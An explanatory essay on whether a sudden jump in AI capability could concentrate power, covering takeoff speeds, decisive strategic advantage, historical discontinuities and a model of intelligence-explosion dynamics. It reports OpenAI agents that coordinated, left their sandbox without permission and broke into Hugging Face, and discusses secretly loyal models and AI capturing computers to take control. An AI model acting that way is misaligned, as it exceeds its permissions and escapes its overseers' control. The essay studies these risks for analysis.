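# Would a Sudden Jump in AI Capability Concentrate Influence in a Few Hands?

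## What is a sudden jump, and what does it mean to hold influence over advanced AI?

People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about whether it will pass human ability gradually or in a sudden jump. A sudden jump, or discontinuity, is a rise in AI capability far faster than the earlier trend would predict. The disagreement matters for politics because a single company or government might make the jump while its rivals stay on the old trend. That developer may then run systems nobody else can match for a while, and most other people may lose any say in what those systems do.

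Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. One proposed cause of a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. A developer's lead is how many months ahead it is of the next developer. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same time. A six-month lead can mean a small gap when progress is slow and a very large one when it is fast. Influence over advanced AI is the ability to decide what advanced AI systems are built to do, who may use them, and for what.

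### Origins of the question

The statistician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965. A machine that is better than people at intellectual work will also be better at designing machines, so it can build a better successor, and the cycle can repeat until machines are far ahead of people. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first part of a series on how one actor might use AI to dominate the rest, traces the idea from Good to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised it in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, then took it up and thought the process might take days or even hours.

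Yudkowsky's best-known opponent was the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected what he called "foom", in which one system improves itself and soon becomes too powerful for anyone else to control. Hanson thought it unlikely that one project, or even a small set of them, would get so far ahead of the rest of the world. But he has also argued, as Matthew Barnett notes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months. Much of their disagreement was about how many projects would share in the growth, which is the part that bears on influence.

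In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. So a singleton need not leave influence in a few hands. Bostrom argued that a bad singleton would be especially dangerous because there would be no rival states to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. He thought it more likely than not that some kind of singleton would eventually form, and described a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology as one possible route.

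The term "decisive strategic advantage", from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may take much more than the power to threaten it with destruction.

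A common test case is the American atomic monopoly after the Second World War. For some years the United States could bomb Soviet cities and the Soviet Union could not respond in kind, and several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that a quick campaign could have won world domination. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, any small group involved would have found it hard to do the same. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. A leader who needs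 that many people has to keep them willing to work, but would not have to if AI did their work instead.

*Superintelligence* treats having a decisive strategic advantage and being willing to use it as separate matters. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines them in a working definition that is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. By this definition, a weapon its owner would never use gives no such advantage, and if a democracy and a terrorist group have identical technology, one can have the advantage while the other does not.

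### Speed, smoothness and the number of actors

Arguments about takeoff often run together how fast AI improves, how smoothly it improves and how many actors share in the improvement.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the speed of a takeoff by how long AI takes to go from human-level to vastly superhuman. A takeoff is slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic output instead. His takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which few economists would call slow.

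Progress is smooth if new systems land roughly where the earlier trend pointed, however steep the trend. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no breaks at the scale of a millimetre but is still very steep. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Many people call this kind of path a "slow takeoff", which has caused much confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time than a sudden one.

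Takeoffs can also differ in how many actors they involve. In 2024, Richard Ngo, who worked on these questions at OpenAI, proposed asking how concentrated or distributed takeoff will be instead of whether it will be fast or slow. A fully concentrated takeoff would happen inside one organisation in one country, and a distributed one would happen across many organisations and countries. Ngo's question is better for studying influence because it is directly about the outcome, whereas speed and smoothness matter as possible causes.

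Sudden jumps can make some AI developers much stronger than others. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that if takeoff lasts hours or weeks, the first developer to enter it ends up far ahead of everyone else. If it lasts months or years, as the series expects with large language models, several projects may be taking off at once without any being far ahead. But a smooth takeoff inside one secretive organisation would still concentrate influence, and a sudden discovery that leaked within a week might not. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, accepted that someone could take over the world "without a step change in anything", though she thought this less likely.

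### Measuring a jump in years

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on what people had reason to expect. AI Impacts, a research group that studied past technologies for clues about AI, measured jumps in years. For a given measure of progress, its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how many years the advance would have taken at the past rate, then subtracts the years that actually passed.

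Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100, so this one is substantial but not large. It calls a discontinuity robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure surprising. Grace and her colleagues found ten large, robust discontinuities, including nuclear weapons, across 37 technological trends.

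The method involves a fair amount of judgement. Researchers decide whether the past trend looks linear or exponential and when a new trend has begun. They also choose the measure, which can determine whether something counts as a jump. The first transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was an enormous jump for short messages, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

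A jump's size in years is also a poor guide to the capability gap unless we know how steep the trend was. The 95-year jump in the example raised performance by only a third. On a measure that doubles every year, a 10-year jump would put the new system at about a thousand times the trend level. AI measures often climb steeply, so a jump too short for AI Impacts to count might still be large enough to matter for influence. Its own illustration from computer chess, a 2007 jump worth a little over five years of earlier progress, falls below the 10-year threshold.

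An intelligence explosion is hard to classify as a sudden jump, because each round of AI improving AI need be only slightly faster than the last. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concedes that this is strictly not a discontinuity, but says it would look much like one to outsiders if growth sped up enough in a short time. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The outsiders' view is the relevant one for the question of who gains control, because rivals have to respond to the rise they see, even if it happened in small steps.

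### What influence consists of

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Influence over AI is narrower, and several people can hold parts of it.

Whoever owns the trained model and the computers it runs on can switch the system off or refuse to share it. People with access can give the system work to do. Owners and users are often different people, but an owner can also keep its best system to itself, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, which is called internal deployment. The people who train the system set its goals, and every copy has those goals, whoever rents it. A developer could use training to make a model secretly loyal to one person. Researchers have already trained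 models with hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect. Governments hold political authority over all of these people, including the power to take the systems from them.

Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, welcomed Ngo's proposal but thought the word "concentrated" was too vague. He distinguished between concentration in AI development, in AI services, and in control over what AI systems do. Development is concentrated if a handful of firms make all the leading models. Services may also be concentrated, or many companies may host models that a few firms made. Control may lie with anyone from a single ruler to billions of users. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI is concentrated and both be right, if one is counting developers and the other is counting users.

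A reader objected that whoever holds the models and the computers can cut everyone else off, and expected them to do so during takeoff. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon, which rents out servers. Amazon has the final say over its machines, but it depends on its customers' money and could not use all those servers itself, so in practice the customers decide what runs on them. Contracts and law could further protect AI users, much as they protect bank account holders. He granted that observers might misjudge who is in control, and that a government able to nationalise AI might have been in control all along.

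Barnett has the stronger argument for ordinary business. But his answer assumes that the owner has no better use for the machines, and a sudden jump puts that assumption in doubt. A developer whose AI can do AI research could use every chip it owns to develop the next model, and the income it gave up might seem small compared with the lead it gained. The more valuable internal use becomes, the more accurate the reader's chain is.

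Control could also pass to the AI itself. AI is aligned if it reliably does what the people controlling it intend, and owning AI that is not aligned may give little influence. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, suggested treating any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately as a "misaligned coalition", since outsiders often don't need to know which of its members is in charge. This framing works well for defence but less well for asking whose wishes will shape the future, because that depends mostly on whether a human ruler controls the AIs or is only their figurehead.

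### The spread of power today

If AI concentrates influence, it will do so in a world that is already very unequal. The 80,000 Hours profile, whose figures date from around September 2025, reports that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are together worth around $1 trillion. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

According to the same profile, a lot of power is still spread out. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, global income inequality is falling, and no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP. The GDP claim holds only after adjusting for local prices, which puts the United States well below a quarter. At market exchange rates, it is slightly above. Companies are far smaller. Walmart, which the profile lists as the largest by revenue, took in $680 billion, equal to about 0.6% of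 the world GDP of $110 trillion. Even that overstates Walmart's share, since revenue includes everything it pays to suppliers.

The inputs to AI are in far fewer hands than the economy as a whole. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These are shares of ownership and production, the first two of Barnett's three meanings. In October 2024, Barnett judged that the third, control, was still fairly diffuse because so many users decided what the systems did through what they asked for and paid for.

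## How could a sudden jump turn a small lead into control by a few?

The leading AI developers of 2026 are only a few months apart, and a few months' lead doesn't give any of them control over the others. The argument that a sudden jump could turn such a lead into control has four steps. First, faster progress turns the lead in months into a wide capability gap. Second, the gap gives the leader economic, cyber or military superiority. Third, rivals can neither catch up nor resist. Fourth, everyone else loses their bargaining power. The argument fails if any one of these steps is wrong. The first follows from fairly simple mathematics, if one assumption about AI research holds. The other three depend on guesses about factories, armies and governments.

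### Bostrom's case for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the speed of AI progress depends on how much effort goes into improving a system and how much the system resists improvement, which he called recalcitrance. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After a point he called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a summary from the book's online reading group, Bostrom also expected recalcitrance to fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* calls this argument one of the most controversial in the book and finds it unconvincing.

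A fast takeoff favours a single winner because competing projects are rarely at the same stage. Grace notes in her account of Bostrom's book that in some historical cases the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. In a takeoff lasting decades, a rival one year behind would stay at nearly the same stage as the leader, but a takeoff lasting a week would be over before that rival had started. In the intermediate case, where the rival begins its own takeoff before the leader has finished, Bostrom thought the leader might still end up decisively ahead, because progress accelerates and much of the gain comes near the end.

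Bostrom thought that factors other than speed also mattered. The leader's ideas might spread to rivals, or a government might take its gains. He also thought that a superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it to form a singleton, partly because people dislike large gambles.

Grace argued that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leader's system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. On this view, the leader pulls away only once its own AI does most of the research. Full automation of AI research is therefore a natural starting point for a calculation.

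### From a lead in months to a capability gap

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) models this period with an equation that economists use for innovation. In the equation, A is the efficiency of a developer's AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. More research labour makes A grow faster, and doubling the labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, where λ is below 1 if researchers mostly get in each other's way. Past progress slows growth because researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

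Once AI does all the research, the labour consists of AI systems, and doubling their efficiency lets the developer run twice as many of them on the same chips. One doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. Write φ for the difference λ − β, and g for the growth rate at the moment of full automation, when efficiency is A₀. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\left(\frac{A}{A_0}\right)^{\varphi}$$

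The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. If r is above 1, φ is positive and progress keeps speeding up. If r is exactly 1, growth holds steady, and if r is below 1 it fades. To solve the equation, consider the quantity (A/A₀)^(−φ). It changes at the constant rate −φg, so it moves in a straight line from its starting value of 1. This gives

$$A(t) = A_0\,(1 - \varphi g t)^{-1/\varphi}$$

When φ is zero the solution is ordinary exponential growth, A₀e^(gt).

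Suppose a follower reaches full automation three months after the leader and then goes through the same stages at the same pace. The follower's efficiency is always what the leader's was three months earlier, so the leader's edge at any moment is the factor by which its systems have improved in the last three months. If improvement is speeding up, the edge widens even though the lead stays at three months.

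In this example, g starts at 1.1 a year, so efficiency initially triples every year. This is close to the recent trend. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year. λ is fixed at 1, and β varies. For r = 1.5, β is 2/3, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 26%. For r = 0.75, β is 4/3.

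| Time since the leader automated its research | Leader's edge if r = 1.5 | Leader's edge if r = 1 | Leader's edge if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.23 times |
| 2 years | 2.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.18 times |
| 2.5 years | 9.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.16 times |

The same three-month lead can grow into a ninefold edge or shrink to almost nothing, depending on r, which researchers have so far estimated only roughly. Even with r at 1.5, most of the widening comes late. In the first year, the edge would grow only from 1.3 to 1.5, and an observer might reasonably conclude that the two developers were still nearly even.

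In Chan and colleagues' own example, which runs faster, efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, r is about 1.4, and progress is ten times faster within about a year and a half. On those figures, the disadvantage of a follower three months behind would grow from about 1.6 times to about 11 times over the same period.

If the jump comes instead from a single discovery that makes one developer's AI ten times as efficient, that developer is immediately ten times ahead, whatever r is. But the lead lasts only until rivals find or copy the method, unless the leader finds another first. An intelligence explosion is more worrying in this respect because the leader's advantage can keep growing even if the follower makes no mistakes.

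The comparison between leader and follower also leaves out most of the world. After two and a half years with r at 1.5, the leader's efficiency is about 1,700 times its starting level and the follower's is about 190 times. Anyone still using the systems available at the start is far behind both. So influence could end up with two or three developers even if none of them gained a decisive lead over the others.

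### What the calculation leaves out

The largest number in the table is the least reliable. At that point the leader's efficiency would be doubling every 19 days, and the formula reaches infinity about three months later. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can now take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that AI improves in rounds, each of which takes time to design, train and test the next system. If a round cannot be shorter than some minimum time, efficiency cannot become infinite by any given date, however much each round adds.

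Ord finds it quite plausible that growth would accelerate, then become a very fast but steady exponential, and finally level off as the technology nears some ceiling. In that case, the leader's advantage would widen while growth accelerates, stop widening once growth is steady, and shrink as the leader slows near the ceiling while the follower keeps advancing. The leader would have its largest advantage for a limited time, which may be enough if it can act within that time. Ord still expects the feedback loop to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

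Computing power matters as well, and a head start is worth little against a rival with much more of it. The equation counts only the labour of AI researchers, but they also need chips to run experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that leaving experiments out makes estimates of growth too optimistic. The calculation also assumes that both developers have the same number of chips. With λ at 1, a follower with twice as many would go through every stage twice as fast. If it started three months late, it would catch up three months after that and then overtake the leader.

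The calculation also leaves out diffusion. A real follower can hire the leader's staff, study its products or steal its code, so it doesn't have to repeat all the work. If this cut the lag from three months to one, the leader's edge after two and a half years at r = 1.5 would be about 2.6 times instead of 9.3.

Finally, A measures efficiency, not intelligence or power. Ord calls the process in such models a "labour explosion" because it increases the number of AI workers. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers can also make each worker cleverer. Chan and colleagues similarly say that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. The gap in what the systems can do could therefore be wider than the gap in efficiency. It could also be narrower if the follower's AI is already good enough at the tasks that matter.

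### From a capability gap to superiority

The step from better AI to superiority in the wider world is the weakest in the argument. Paul Christiano gave the basic reason in a guest note for Grace's reading group. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or an alliance. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is big enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

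Today's leading developers are much larger than that, so they would need a smaller jump. A company with a $100 billion budget would need about a hundredfold jump, which is still ten times the edge in the most extreme case in the table. Meanwhile, the follower's AI would be working for somebody else.

One participant in the reading group answered that a project might not need to outproduce the whole world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal faster than the world can grow. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its property confiscated than to seize other people's. That seems right for a firm whose advantage is mainly commercial, but less convincing for one that has had months of exclusive access to AI that can design weapons.

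Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone. At present, economies grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output directly into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger, so the larger of two economies pulls further ahead. The mathematics resembles that of the efficiency race, except that the advantage comes from size instead of a head start.

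Trade makes it harder for a country with less than half of world output to turn a lead into control, because the others can trade with one another and grow as a single, larger bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Forethought points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be a little over 70%, and the country could then cut off trade without facing a larger bloc. Its economy would suffer at first, since no country makes everything it needs. Just rebuilding the supply chain for advanced chips would be a huge task.

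A single company would need to grow much more to gain control. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If a rival would catch up in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake the rest of the world in time, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that just after AGI, capital would double closer to once a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. It considers the scenario plausible but unlikely, and later added that a full software intelligence explosion might make the required speed more attainable.

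These sums show why the step is weak. Software can improve in days, but machines that build other machines need mines, power stations and permits. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. A modest capability lead may therefore be worth more than an enormous one if it lasts three years instead of three months.

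Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to be completing separate cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. Instead, they coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not asked for this, but a developer that wanted to attack could presumably use similar abilities. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent might come to control everything, describes how an AI could use captured computers to improve its own software, and then capture better-defended ones.

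Military superiority lies somewhere between the two. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, and give cyberspace as an example. A state already has an army, a budget and the legal right to build weapons, so it starts closer to control than a company does. The weakness of this step is therefore more reassuring about companies acting alone than about governments or companies working with them.

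### When rivals can neither catch up nor resist

A leader with superior AI still has to act before its rivals can defend themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this in a simple model of two AI systems, in which the more advanced one attacks and the other defends. The attack succeeds if planning and carrying it out takes less time than the defender's lag behind the attacker plus the time the defender needs to protect itself.

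In one of their examples, the attack takes 100 units of time, the defence takes 50, and the defender starts 51 units late. The attack comes at 100 and the defence would have been ready at 101, so the attacker wins. If both sides have fewer resources, so that the attack and the defence each take 50% longer, and the defender still starts 51 units late, the attack comes at 150 and the defence is ready at 126, so the defender survives.

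The length of takeoff doesn't directly affect the outcome in this model, because both systems have to go through it. This is compatible with Bostrom's view that a fast takeoff produces a single winner, because speed can change the model's other quantities, such as how long an attack takes to prepare. If fast progress gives the leader an AI that can prepare an attack in weeks, while its nearest rival is still three months behind, the attack comes before the rival has begun its defence. If takeoff is fast but attacks still take a year to prepare, a three-month lag may not matter much. The model also assumes that the leading system attacks as soon as it can, that nobody bargains, and that both sides know who is ahead. In practice, people in charge of a leading developer might hold back, or might not realise how far ahead they were.

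Governments could be slower to respond than a rival AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by running the last century's events at ten times their speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Technology could speed up this much while people and their procedures did not. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days in advance. At the fastest point in the table above, 15 days is most of the time the leader's AI would take to double its efficiency.

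Rivals might be unable to resist a leader even if it never attacked them. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves against AI. AI can now find large numbers of security holes in important software, so software developers need AI to repair them in time. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and armies to face other armies that use it. As long as several AI developers sell similar systems, customers can choose among them.

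Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other on the relevant trends for the last couple of years. In an intelligence explosion, once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could make other developers' systems useless as protection against the leader's, leaving the leader's own AI as the only adequate defence. In Cotra's example, we might have to rely on Anthropic's AI, Claude, to protect us from Claude.

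The police and the armed forces would then depend on one company. If the company had trained its AI to be loyal to its chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the government. The company might also refuse to sell its best AI. With enough superintelligent labour, it could perhaps develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra proposes legal duties on developers to prevent both outcomes.

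Her argument extends Bostrom's by describing how the leader could gain control without conquering anybody. Governments would make themselves dependent on it through a series of sensible purchases. But this only works if second-best AI gives poor protection, and how well it protects will vary a great deal depending on the kind of attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain why in the case of software. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one security hole, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. If the defender has the resources to find nearly all of them, the attacker has little left to use. A government with older AI and many chips might therefore protect its computers quite well. It would have a harder time against engineered viruses, because they spread by themselves, while someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one by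 one.

At first, the AI company and the government also depend on each other. The company needs electricity, chips, courts and physical security, all of which a government can withhold. Cotra's scenario becomes dangerous when the company no longer needs the government but the government can't do without the company's AI.

### What everyone else has left to bargain with

Strong people and countries have usually had reasons not to take everything from weak ones. *Paths to singleton* gives two: conquest takes a lot of resources, and the most valuable thing weak people have is often their skills, which are hard to exploit by force. Advanced AI could remove both reasons. A much stronger AI might need few resources to conquer others, and it could run copies of itself on captured computers, using them as well as the previous owner did.

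Much the same applies to bargaining within a country, where workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders and officials can stall. Chan and colleagues expect that automating the main functions of the state could, in the longer run, reduce how much human cooperation anyone needs to seize or keep power. People might keep the right to vote, but leaders could ignore the result without depending on the voters' work.

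This would not happen to everyone at once. Forethought points out that AI labour is most valuable when combined with things that people all over the world own, such as factories, raw materials and their own physical labour. In its example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use existing German machines to build robots. The factory owners then have bargaining power, and the robots are in Germany. Their share of the gains depends on how many companies sell the AI labour. If several American companies compete, the Germans may keep most of the gains, but a single company could charge monopoly prices and take most of them, and might in time buy the factories too.

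So people who own or operate physical things could keep their bargaining power longer than people who work at a computer. They lose it once robots can build more robots without them. For most people, the number of competing developers in the first few years may matter more than exactly how far ahead the leader is.

### The shrinking group inside the leading developer

One company's lead would not by itself put control in a few hands, since a company employs many people. Bostrom distinguished between the number of people who work on a project and the number who control it. In an ordinary company, researchers who dislike what their employer is doing can argue, resign, go to a competitor or talk to a journalist, and an employer who can't replace them has to listen.

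Automated research removes a company's need to listen to its human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, per day. In one test, AI systems doing research tasks for up to eight hours used about 500,000 tokens each. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher needs no more computing power to run than today's systems.

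The change has already begun. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. This can shrink the group of people with influence even if nobody plans a takeover, because AI is cheaper than a specialist and at some point a human in the process mostly slows it down. A company could keep all its staff and still end up with only a handful of people who know what its best systems are doing.

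For a while, partial automation might spread influence rather than concentrate it. If AI does nine-tenths of the research, progress depends on the people who do the remaining tenth, and they could demand a great deal. Their power would be greatest just before the company automated that tenth too, so staff who wanted lasting checks on their employer would have to secure them before that happened.

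A smaller inner group would also help the company stay ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI did the research, because no human would hold the important secrets. Stopping AI systems from leaking should be much easier than stopping a whole industry of people from doing so. If the commenter is right, automation slows the spread of secrets when the follower needs them most. It also removes people who might have warned the public, because the knowledge that lets an employee help a competitor also lets them blow the whistle.

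The AI researchers could in principle take over some of this work. A company with millions of them could assign thousands to audit its decisions and report abuses to its board or a regulator. But aligned AI will report on its controllers only if the controllers want it to, or if someone outside the company can make them allow it.

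## How likely is a jump of that kind?

A sudden jump in the strict sense, where one new system is ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend, looks unlikely. Few technologies have clearly made such a jump, and AI Impacts found none in the two AI trends it examined. A smooth acceleration steep enough to look like a jump to outsiders is more plausible, and measurements from 2026 suggest that such an acceleration may have begun at a leading developer. Either could put a single developer far ahead of the rest. History is a reasonable guide to how likely a strict jump is, but the chance of an acceleration depends mostly on how AI research works.

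### Jumps in past technologies

The main historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They had no formal selection procedure, and AI Impacts (2019) warns that the sample is probably heavily biased towards large discontinuities. The results are therefore a rough upper limit on how often technologies jump.

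The final count covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more. In 12 trends, or 32%, a hundred-year jump also stood out clearly from earlier progress. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, or about 1% over a decade.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind these large, clear jumps, and they are an odd collection. They include the Pyramid of Djoser and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. Another is the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. It was meant to frighten Parisians and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. In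 cases like these, someone may simply have wanted an extreme machine that nobody had bothered to build.

Other cases involved a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. The first to do so averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, because 16 years of gradual improvement showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Similarly, an intercontinental ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, so the first one to succeed was bound to beat every aircraft by a wide margin. Anyone following rocket development could have predicted this.

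Nuclear weapons combined a threshold with new physics and an enormous budget. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

This fits a broader pattern in the data, in which jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of a ship. These features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Progress was smoother on measures closer to what people were trying to achieve. Korzekwa (2022) adds in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, though it tends to improve quickly afterwards. For example, the first transatlantic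 telegraph cable worked for about a month.

The two AI trends in the study, computer chess and image recognition, had no ten-year jumps. But smaller jumps can matter too. AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition, yet it changed the whole field. A smaller jump can also widen a developer's lead. If a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival builds a system one year ahead of the trend, its lead suddenly grows to 15 months.

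Changes in the rate of progress were more common than large, clear jumps. Grace found a relatively sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change came with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a warning of more fast progress, and rivals could fall further behind while still trying to copy the first advance.

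Whether something is a jump or an acceleration can also depend on the curve one expected. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola, a curve that keeps steepening until it reaches infinity at a definite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. An intelligence explosion with r above 1 would follow the same kind of curve. The warship curve reached infinity in the late 1860s, so actual growth had to fall below it, and on many measures nobody built a bigger ship than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

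### Grace's list and Christiano's reply

In February 2018, Grace announced a collection of reasons to expect a jump in AI capability at around human level. She didn't find any of them very compelling, but suspected she was missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed.

One argument on her list came from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and broadly similar in design, yet only humans have gone to the moon. A small improvement in AI near the human level might have similarly large effects. Another argument was that general intelligence might depend on a single algorithm that no one has found yet, in which case AI would be mediocre until someone found it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and overtook the best existing programs within hours, showed how quickly a system can pass through the human range.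 A further argument was that once a developer has trained one system that can do a researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

The list also included thresholds at which AI becomes much more valuable to its users. An AI that can do 95% of a job may still need a person beside it all day, while one that can do all of it replaces the person. AI's economic value could therefore jump even if its ability improved steadily, just as the Atlantic record jumped while aeroplanes improved steadily. This argument has the clearest support of any on the list in AI Impacts' historical research.

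In an account of takeoff published the same month, Paul Christiano wrote that he expected progress to be very fast but continuous. He reasoned that many people would be trying to build powerful AI, and that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so the slightly worse version should come first. AI that is mediocre at improving AI would therefore arrive before AI that is excellent at it, and would already be speeding up research and changing the economy.

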